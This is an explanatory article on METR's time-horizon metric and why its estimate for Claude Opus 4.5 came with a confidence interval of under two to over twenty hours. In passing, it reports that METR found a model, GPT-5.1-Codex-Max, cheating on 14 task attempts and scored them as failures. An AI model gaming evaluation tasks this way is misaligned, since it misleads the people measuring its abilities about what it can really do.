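# Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time-horizon estimate and its wide confidence interval

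## What is a time horizon, and how does METR estimate one?

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability as a length of human working time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models to help companies and the public understand their abilities and risks. In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

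Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the method behind that figure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, as a way to track AI progress over many years. Researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which they score each new model. Models score low on a benchmark at first but eventually get nearly everything right, and researchers then write a harder one. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that to compare a 2017 model with a 2025 model, people had to estimate informally how much harder the newer benchmark was. He and his colleagues wanted a single scale for the whole period, and they chose the time a task takes a human.

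### The tasks

METR's original task suite, which it now calls Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), had 170 tasks. METR followed it with an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, in January 2026. The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources for the original 170 tasks.

Sixty-six of the tasks are "software atomic actions", or SWAA, which are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds. In one, the model has to pick the file most likely to contain a password from four file names: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which cannot complete longer tasks.

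Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's own benchmark of work in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They run from one minute to thirty hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from sample files. *Think Fast* (2026), a later paper that uses the public part of HCAST, mentions other tasks: setting up a basic web server, breaking into a practice database, and altering images very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

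The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering problems in machine learning, and METR rates each at eight hours. In one, the solver receives a small language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) are in scrambled order, and must restore as much of the model's original performance as possible. The solver can study the numbers for traces of the old order, retrain parts of the model, or do both. The score depends on how well the repaired model predicts ordinary web text.

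Every task in the suite is self-contained and scored by code. These features make the measurement practical, but they also make the tasks different from most of what people do at work.

### How long a task takes a person

To give each task a length, METR paid people to do it against the clock. It calls such a timed attempt a human baseline. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, with bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, 2,529 hours of work in all. (METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks, with a tool that could register a two-second answer properly.)

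METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times have a long upper tail, so one very slow worker would dominate an ordinary average. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimates in a note for METR that ordinary averages would have increased the measured task lengths by about 25%.

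METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length from human baselines. This is defensible, because many people failed for reasons that have little to do with the task (they lacked the particular expertise, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on). But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the people who succeeded were presumably the faster workers. Kwa and colleagues accept that their length estimates for these tasks may be too low as a result. No baseline succeeded on 21 HCAST tasks, so METR's researchers estimated those lengths themselves. Rein recalls that one of these tasks was a cybersecurity problem that involved finding two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm.

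Task lengths are approximate, whether they come from human baselines or researchers' estimates. METR (2026) later calculated that 80% of single baselines fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a good objection to Rein about using human time to measure difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, but the second task is harder in an obvious sense. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already answer science questions that very few people can answer, yet they struggle with longer tasks that most people can do, and time may be closer to the number of steps a task needs. He called this speculative. Kwa and colleagues provide a better, empirical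 defence in the March 2025 version, where they found that models' average success rate falls steadily with the logarithm of human time. The correlation is −0.91, stronger than the roughly 0.73 between the success rates of two different models.

### From attempts to a curve

METR then gives the same tasks to a model. Because a language model only produces text, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands on a computer, see the results and decide what to do next. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the passing threshold at human level. On RE-Bench, an attempt passes only if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the problem.

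Success rates are high on short tasks and low on long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the length of that task in human time, and ln is the natural logarithm. The function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when x is zero. METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the slope, and a larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The equation can also be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to compute with.

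Suppose a model passes eight of ten attempts at a 15-minute task and two of ten attempts at a 4-hour task. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short task and 1 to 4 on the long one. On the logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the logarithm of task length, so the even-odds point lies midway between the two tasks on a logarithmic scale. The model's time horizon is therefore √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes, although it never attempted a one-hour task. The odds fell by a factor of 16 as task length rose by a factor of 16, so the slope parameter β is 1.

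The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve stands at 0.8. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For the invented model this is 60 × 1/4 = 15 minutes, which matches its eight passes in ten. If β were 2 and h stayed the same, it would be 60 × 1/2 = 30 minutes. The table shows the chance of success under both slopes.

| Task length | β = 1 | β = 2 |
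|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 2% |

Both columns describe a model with a one-hour horizon, but the first model fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on long ones. Real models have looked more like the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a slope close to 1. Across the models in the revised paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

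The curve can pass exactly through the data for two tasks but not for 170, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n so that one large family does not dominate the fit. METR fits a separate curve for each model. To estimate the confidence interval, it randomly resamples the data many times and refits the curve each time.

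A model that passes one-hour tasks "half the time" falls somewhere between passing every task on half of its attempts and always passing half of the tasks but never the others, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current estimates. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

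### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are human working time, used to indicate how difficult a task is. People often mistake them for the length of time a model can work unattended. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* judged that readers had often misinterpreted METR's chart because its measures are complex. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against interpreting a time horizon as the time a model can work unattended.

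A long task, in METR's sense, is work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

A time horizon also depends on whose hours are counted. METR's baseliners had no prior context for the tasks, much like a new hire or a freelancer. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues timed both outside contractors and the code's maintainers on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If that ratio held for larger jobs,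 a five-hour horizon would correspond to between 17 minutes and an hour of work by someone who knows the codebase. A handful of small issues is weak evidence for the exact ratio, but it is hard to doubt that people who know the codebase are faster.

The figure does not carry over to other kinds of work either. Kwa reports in his note for METR that the same method gave fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, in part because the models see poorly. Even within software, the suite's problems tend to be tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear success criteria, a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas they would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and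 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict.

Later evidence supports this. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI that the real research tasks a model can handle are far shorter than projections from METR's chart imply. He mostly criticizes how forecasters have used the measure. METR never claimed that the suite represents all intellectual work, and the messiness result was already a reason to expect such a gap.

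For the same reasons, a five-hour horizon does not justify giving the model every shorter task. A 50% success rate is too low where errors are serious or hard to spot, and Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

### From single estimates to a trend

Kwa and colleagues were more interested in how fast time horizons were growing than in any one model's horizon. They plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, in which the horizon is multiplied by the same factor over equal periods of time. The slope of the line gives the horizon's doubling time.

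In the March 2025 version, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249 days. The revised version, which adds newer models, puts it at 207 days. Its models range from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, which makes the slope fairly trustworthy even though the individual points are not. If METR's estimate for one model is off by a factor of two, that is an error of only one doubling out of nearly twelve. Many of the errors are also shared across models. A suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the line up without changing its slope much.

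The straight line treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, which is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated from the data how human time translates into difficulty for AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

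The 2025 paper already included weak evidence that time horizons had begun to grow faster. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days in the March version and 143 days in the revised one. They had little confidence in the faster rate because it was based on so few models, and they kept seven months as their headline estimate.

Those two rates imply different time horizons for late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon in the March paper, at 59 minutes. Nine months of growth would raise that to about 2 hours 24 minutes at one doubling every 212 days, or to about six hours at one doubling every 104 days.

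## What did METR report for Claude Opus 4.5?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, described the release as an attempt to retake the lead in coding from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3, both released within the previous week. On 19 December, METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart with a longer time horizon than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had been the longest METR had published.

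A gap of a few weeks is normal, since METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks. Staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks and choose a scaffold that suits it. They then run about a thousand attempts on the test tasks, check them for cheating, and rescore where necessary.

### The announcement

In a thread on X, METR reported an estimated 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% figure was the highest METR had published at the time, but it was still evaluating other recent models. It added Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 only in early February 2026, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

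The estimate is about 60% of an eight-hour working day, and the interval ranges from less than a quarter of a working day to about two and a half working days. That range is wide enough to include both a model that would usually fail at a job that takes a person a whole morning and one that would usually succeed at a job that takes a full day.

METR doubted that the model's horizon was near the top of the range. It said its suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper bound, and that it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon of more than 20 hours. It based this judgement on its staff's experience with Opus 4.5, the model's benchmark scores, and its performance on particular tasks, including some outside the suite. Only a month earlier, METR had judged that the suite could still measure models meaningfully better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

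The report in which METR made that judgement also shows how large a step 20 hours would have been. In it, METR lists jobs it thinks would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as recreating a Flash video game after interacting with it. METR had built two tasks of this length: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game written to a specification. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including an early version of it, failed all five attempts at each. METR also extrapolated OpenAI's progress under deliberately aggressive assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Opus 4.5 came from a different company, but a 20-hour horizon in November 2025 would have been far ahead of that projection.

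According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR considered the upper limit likely noise from limited test data. METR explained more specifically that the suite lacked the long tasks that could have ruled out such a high value. The article also wrongly states that the test covers only 14 samples. The suite had 170 tasks, and 14 was one critic's count of those between one and four hours long.

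The lower end of the interval deserves more weight than the upper end, because METR's caveat concerned only the upper end. In 2.5% of the random redraws, the selected tasks were hard enough to bring the estimate below 1 hour 49 minutes. In his note for METR (2026), Kwa insists that METR intends its error bars to be taken seriously, and says he has no idea whether the model's true time horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

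Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five, was 27 minutes. That was shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes and only one minute longer than the horizon METR had measured for GPT-5 in August. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly eleven times its 80% horizon, while the ratio for earlier models was usually between four and six. METR attributed the larger ratio to a flatter success curve, since Opus 4.5 did relatively well on the longer tasks.

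### Comparison with earlier models

METR tested Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, the same suite it had used for earlier models. The table shows the estimates, in minutes, that METR listed for that suite in January 2026. The last column is the upper end of each interval divided by the estimate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44–144 | 1.7 |
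| o3 | 94 | 48–165 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | 56–215 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 59–252 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 81–411 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110–1,268 | 4.4 |

For the first six models, the lower end of the interval is about half the estimate and the upper end is roughly double. The upper end moved further from the estimate as horizons grew, but slowly until Opus 4.5.

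The interval for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the 109 to 1,225 minutes METR announced in December. Another table in METR's January post has 104 to 1,285. The estimate is 289 minutes each time. METR's intervals come from random resampling, so they probably differ only because METR ran the resampling again.

METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did rise, from 162 minutes in November, with an interval from 75 to 350, to 173 minutes by January. A comment on the forum thread *tdko's shortform* lists earlier estimates for four other models: 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4, 92 for o3, 113 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 137 for GPT-5. The January estimates for all five models are between 1% and 8% higher than the earlier ones.

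METR's January post lists the new figures without explaining the revision. All five moved in the same direction, so the most likely cause is a change to METR's data or analysis that affected every model, rather than a correction to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR probably made the change before it announced Opus 4.5, whose estimate stayed at 289 minutes. METR later found a mistake in its curve fitting, but that cannot be the cause because METR did not correct it until March 2026.

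METR's scoring decisions can change an estimate by much more than this revision did. In its November report, METR identified 14 attempts in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated, and counted them as failures. Counting them as passes would have raised the model's horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Excluding seven tasks that METR considered faulty would instead have given a horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together would have given about 5 hours 15 minutes, longer than the official figure for Opus 4.5.

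METR had good reasons not to make those changes. The cheating was unambiguous, and METR had searched for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, which biases the result upward. Leaving out the seven tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%. Scoring decisions like that one therefore affect the number of hours more than the comparison between two models, provided METR applies the same rules to both.

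### The size of the jump

Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289/173 = 1.67 times as long as the previous record, which is about three quarters of a doubling (log₂(1.67) ≈ 0.74). At one doubling every seven months, that is about five months of progress, between two models released less than a week apart. With the figure METR first announced for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio is 1.78, or nearly six months of progress. But METR's TH1.0 estimates for models released since 2024 give a doubling time of 109 days, and at that rate the increase equals less than three months of progress.

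The release dates make the jump look more sudden than it was. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been a modest step, with a horizon 25% longer than GPT-5's after three and a half months, when a seven-month doubling time would have produced an increase of about 41%. Measured from GPT-5, the record rose from 138 minutes in early August to 289 in late November, slightly more than one doubling in about 110 days. This is fast, but close to the 104-day doubling time in Kwa and colleagues' March paper.

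The increase over Anthropic's earlier models was larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR had added to its chart at the end of September, had a horizon of 122 minutes, so Opus 4.5's was 2.4 times as long.

These ratios compare point estimates. The interval for Opus 4.5 extends down to 110 minutes, which is well below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's previous record and also below the estimates for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Taken alone, the interval is consistent with Opus 4.5 being no better than a model from August.

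But the overlap exaggerates the doubt about which model was ahead. METR gave the models the same tasks, and a harder selection would tend to lower all their horizons together. Because METR calculates each model's interval separately, this shared uncertainty widens both intervals, although much of it would cancel out in a direct comparison. For example, if a harder suite had cut both horizons by a third, the estimates would be 193 and 115 minutes, and Opus 4.5 would still be ahead by 67%.

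The cancellation is only partial, because tasks that are hard for one model may not be hard for another. Kwa says the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than those for single estimates, and he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Opus 4.5's 67% lead is well above that range, so it probably had a longer time horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the true lead could easily have been much smaller or larger.

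### The distance from the trend line

Judging from METR's November report, Opus 4.5's 289-minute estimate was at least about 1.7 times as high as the long-run, seven-month trend predicted. METR placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes between the predictions of that trend and the faster, four-month trend, so the seven-month trend predicted less than 162 minutes for mid-November. That prediction would have risen by less than 2% in the few days before Opus 4.5 came out.

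Assuming a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for late November is about 2 hours 24 minutes. Opus 4.5's estimate is twice that, which similarly puts it ahead of the trend, by one doubling, or seven months. This result is approximate because it assumes Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exactly on the trend line.

The faster growth rates from the 2025 paper fit the new estimate better. Starting from the same model, the revised 143-day rate predicts about 3 hours 42 minutes, and the original 104-day rate predicts about six hours. Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes falls between them, but its confidence interval contains the predictions from all three rates, including the slowest.

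## Why did the interval run from under two hours to over twenty?

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 tasks, which represent a much larger range of software work. A different set of 170 tasks would have produced a different time horizon, and the confidence interval is METR's estimate of how much the result could vary. METR cannot write hundreds of new task suites, so it uses a bootstrap, a standard statistical method that builds many imitation suites from the real one.

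### How the bootstrap works

METR's data have three levels: families of similar tasks, the tasks in each family, and the model's attempts at each task. METR resamples all three. Kwa and colleagues outlined the procedure in 2025, and METR gave more detail in a research note of March 2026. For each model, METR's code does the following:

1. Draw task families at random, as many as the suite contains. Each family returns to the pool after its draw, so some families come up several times and others never.
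2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit a new logistic curve, and record its 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons, so it leaves out the shortest 250 and the longest 250.

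The redraws differ a lot from the real suite. With dozens of families in the pool, any one family has a 37% chance of being left out of a redraw. A task from a large family can be left out at either of two steps, so its chance is about 53%. A typical redraw therefore lacks more than a third of the original tasks and counts many of the others two or three times.

METR redraws families and tasks, not just its roughly 1,360 attempts (170 tasks with eight attempts each), because attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. If a model always passes a task, the last seven of its eight passes add very little information. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that attempts are independent "certainly wrong". An interval based on that assumption would be much too narrow.

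Random redrawing probably also explains why METR has published slightly different upper ends for Opus 4.5 (1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes). METR gives no reason, but its January 2026 post has two tables with intervals on the old suite for the same four models, and the differences between them have no pattern. In the second table, both ends are slightly higher for o3 and lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the interval for Opus 4.5 is wider at both ends. The four estimates are identical in the two tables, whereas a correction to the data would probably have changed them. With 10,000 redraws, chance would usually move an end of the interval by only 1% or 2%. The differences reach about 5%, so METR may have used fewer redraws for at least one of the tables.

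### What the interval covers

The interval is wide mostly because the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Tasks that take a person the same time can vary widely in difficulty for a model, and with few tasks at each length, a couple of unusually easy or hard ones can move the curve. METR considers this the most important source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

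Luck in individual attempts seems to matter less. In January 2026, METR reran five models on the original 170 tasks after moving to new testing software. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes. Among the other four models, the largest changes were a rise and a fall of about a third each. These changes include any effect of the new software as well as luck, but are still smaller than the usual factor of two.

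Other errors do not widen the interval. METR keeps each task's length the same in every redraw, even where the length is a researcher's guess, and always fits a logistic curve. If the lengths are wrong or the curve has the wrong shape, all 10,000 horizons share the mistake. They also share any mistake in METR's decisions about which attempts count as cheating.

The bootstrap also cannot produce tasks that METR never wrote. No task in the suite takes a person more than about 30 hours, so none of the imitation suites contains a longer one. METR did not pick its tasks at random from a larger list either. Nguyen and Fithian explain that a time horizon is defined for a particular distribution of tasks, and Kwa admits in his note for METR that this distribution is "not super well-defined". The interval therefore describes how much the estimate would vary across suites that METR might have built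 in the same way, which is narrower than what most readers want to know.

### The shortage of long tasks

To measure a five-hour horizon well, METR needs many tasks that take around five hours and that the model passes about half the time. Kwa and colleagues made this point in 2025 and warned that building a task suite for very long horizons could be impractical.

The original suite had few such tasks. METR counts 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, well above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and one critic counted a different 14 between one and four hours, below the estimate. Of the rest, 66 take 30 seconds or less, and 76 take either between a minute and an hour or between four and eight hours.

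Seven of the 14 long tasks are probably the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, which leaves only about seven to show whether a model's horizon is closer to 10 hours or 20. On average, a redraw includes only seven to nine of the 14 long tasks.

Fourteen tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Suppose a model always passes half the tasks of some length and always fails the other half. If its success rate is measured on 14 of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/14), or about 13 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 26 points either way. METR's curve is more precise because it combines evidence from tasks of every length, but the small number of tasks limits it too.

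METR had few tasks over two hours long because writing tasks and timing people on them was so expensive. Kwa says he and his colleagues did only as much work as they needed to get a sufficiently robust result. They also preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones. This was reasonable while the aim was to estimate a long-run trend, but by the time METR tested Opus 4.5, Kwa considered the shortage a growing problem.

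### The effect of a flat curve

The shortage of long tasks cannot fully explain the wide interval. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same suite a month earlier and reported an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end of that interval is 4.7 times the lower end, compared with 11.2 times for Opus 4.5. Most of the difference comes from the slope of the curve.

The slope follows from the two horizons that METR published for each model. Since the 80% time horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β),

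h / (80% time horizon) = 4^(1/β)

and taking logarithms gives

β = ln 4 / ln(h / 80% time horizon)

For Opus 4.5, with horizons of 289 and 27 minutes, β = 1.386/2.371, or about 0.585. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with horizons of 162 and 32 minutes, β is about 0.85. (METR's revised 50% horizon of 173 minutes would make it 0.82.)

A low slope makes the horizon more sensitive to small changes in success rates. In the formula for the success curve, p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), the derivative of σ is

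σ′(x) = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))² = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

so by the chain rule

dp/d(ln t) = −β · p(1 − p)

At the horizon, p is one half, so p(1 − p) is one quarter and the success rate falls at a rate of β/4 per unit of ln t. An increase of one unit in ln t multiplies the task length by e, or about 2.7.

Now suppose a redraw contains slightly harder tasks, and the model's success rate near its horizon drops by an amount Δp. The point where the curve crosses 50% moves to shorter tasks. Close to the horizon the curve is almost a straight line with a gradient of β/4, so the crossing point moves by

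Δ(ln h) = Δp / (β/4) = 4Δp/β

and the horizon changes by a factor of e^(4Δp/β). For a drop of 10 percentage points, this factor is e^(0.4/0.585) ≈ 2.0 for Opus 4.5 and e^(0.4/0.85) ≈ 1.6 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The same drop would reduce Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to about 146, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's from 162 to about 101.

The logistic formula can also convert the published intervals from minutes into success rates. With a slope of 0.585, a model with a horizon of 109 minutes would pass about 36% of tasks that take 289 minutes, and a model with a horizon of 1,225 minutes would pass about 70%. The table shows the same conversion for both models, using the figures METR first announced.

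| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 162 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 32 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Slope (β) | 0.85 | 0.585 |
| 95% confidence interval | 75–350 minutes | 109–1,225 minutes |
| Upper end ÷ lower end | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| Same interval, as a success rate on tasks as long as the 50% horizon | 34–66% | 36–70% |

METR estimated Opus 4.5's success rate on five-hour tasks about as precisely as it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's on tasks of two hours and 42 minutes. But because the curve for Opus 4.5 is flat, a similar range of success rates corresponds to a much larger range of hours. With a slope of 0.85, the interval for Opus 4.5 would have run from about two and a half hours to 13.

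This comparison is approximate because it holds the slope fixed, while METR refits the slope in every redraw. It also assumes the curve really is flat, although the flatness may be partly an artefact of how METR fits its curves.

### Why the upper end was further away

The interval extends further above the estimate than below it. In METR's January table, the upper end is 4.4 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.6 times the lower end.

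Many shorter tasks constrain the lower end of the interval, but few tasks constrain the upper end. With a slope of 0.585, a model with a horizon of 289 minutes would pass about 43% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 1,225 minutes would pass about 63%. Across 14 long tasks, that is a difference of about three passes. Resampling the tasks can easily produce that difference by omitting a few of the failures and counting a few of the successes twice.

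Refitting the slope makes the imbalance worse. When a redraw includes easier long tasks, the curve rises at the long end and stays about the same at the short end, so it becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

For example, suppose Opus 4.5's success rate on 27-minute tasks stays at 80%, but its success rate on 289-minute tasks rises from 50% to 60%. The logarithm of the odds now falls from ln 4 = 1.386 to ln 1.5 = 0.405 between those two lengths, which are 2.371 apart on the logarithmic scale. The new slope is (1.386 − 0.405)/2.371 ≈ 0.414, and the new horizon is

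289 × e^(0.405/0.414) ≈ 770 minutes

or nearly 13 hours. If the success rate on 289-minute tasks falls to 40% instead, the slope rises to about 0.756 and the horizon drops only to about 169 minutes. A ten-point rise multiplies the horizon by 2.7, while a ten-point fall divides it by 1.7.

More long tasks would reduce the problem, because a model's failures on them would lower the curve at long task lengths. In TH1.1, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was only 2.3 times the estimate.

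### How precise the estimate was

Kwa says METR's error bars widened with models like Opus 4.5 as the task suite approached saturation, the point at which the best models pass too many tasks for the suite to measure them well.

His remark that the true horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours is quite modest, given how flat the curve is. With a slope of 0.585, a model with a 3.5-hour horizon would pass about 45% of tasks that take 289 minutes, and a model with a 6.5-hour horizon would pass about 54%. If the model either always passed or always failed each task, METR would need roughly 470 tasks of about that length to measure the success rate to within 4.5 points either way, but the whole suite had 170.

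Both of Kwa's values are also well inside the interval. METR publishes only the interval's two ends, but the redrawn horizons probably cluster around the estimate. If they follow a bell curve on each side of it on a logarithmic scale, about half lie between three and a half and eight hours. Two hours and 20 hours are both unlikely compared with five.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models share a suite and therefore some of the same errors. The published intervals do not show how much error two models share, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how much it could matter. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two models' log horizons, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The standard error of the difference is then

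√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.39 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.62 for Opus 4.5, if the two unequal sides of the Opus 4.5 interval are averaged. If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.73, and the chance that Opus 4.5 really had the longer horizon is about 79%. If the errors instead had a correlation of about 0.73, like that between different models' success rates, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.43 and the chance would rise to about 91%.

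The true correlation may well be lower, since Kwa expects comparisons to be only slightly more precise. Even at a correlation of 0.73, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from about a quarter shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's to about four times as long, at 95% confidence.

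## How much did the figure depend on the curve fitted to the results?

A logistic curve falls steadily as tasks get longer, but Claude Opus 4.5's success rate apparently did not. Users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers and forecasters post, estimated the model's success rate at different task lengths by eye from METR's histogram of its results. The table compares their estimates with the fitted curve, calculated with a time horizon of 289 minutes and a slope of 0.585.

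| Task length | Success rate, as readers estimated it | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | about 25% | 53–63% |
| 4–16 hours | about 50% | 33–53% |
| 16–32 hours | 0% | 25–33% |

On these estimates, Opus 4.5 did worse on tasks of two to four hours than on tasks several times as long. One reader saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not in most of OpenAI's models.

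Figures that METR published later support the estimate for 4–16 hour tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the public tasks that Opus 4.5 failed at least once, including four of the five RE-Bench problems in the enlarged suite. Its success rates on those four were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The fifth is not listed, so the model must have passed it every time, which makes its average across the five 40%. The fitted curve gives 43% for eight-hour tasks, the length METR assigned to RE-Bench problems in the original suite.

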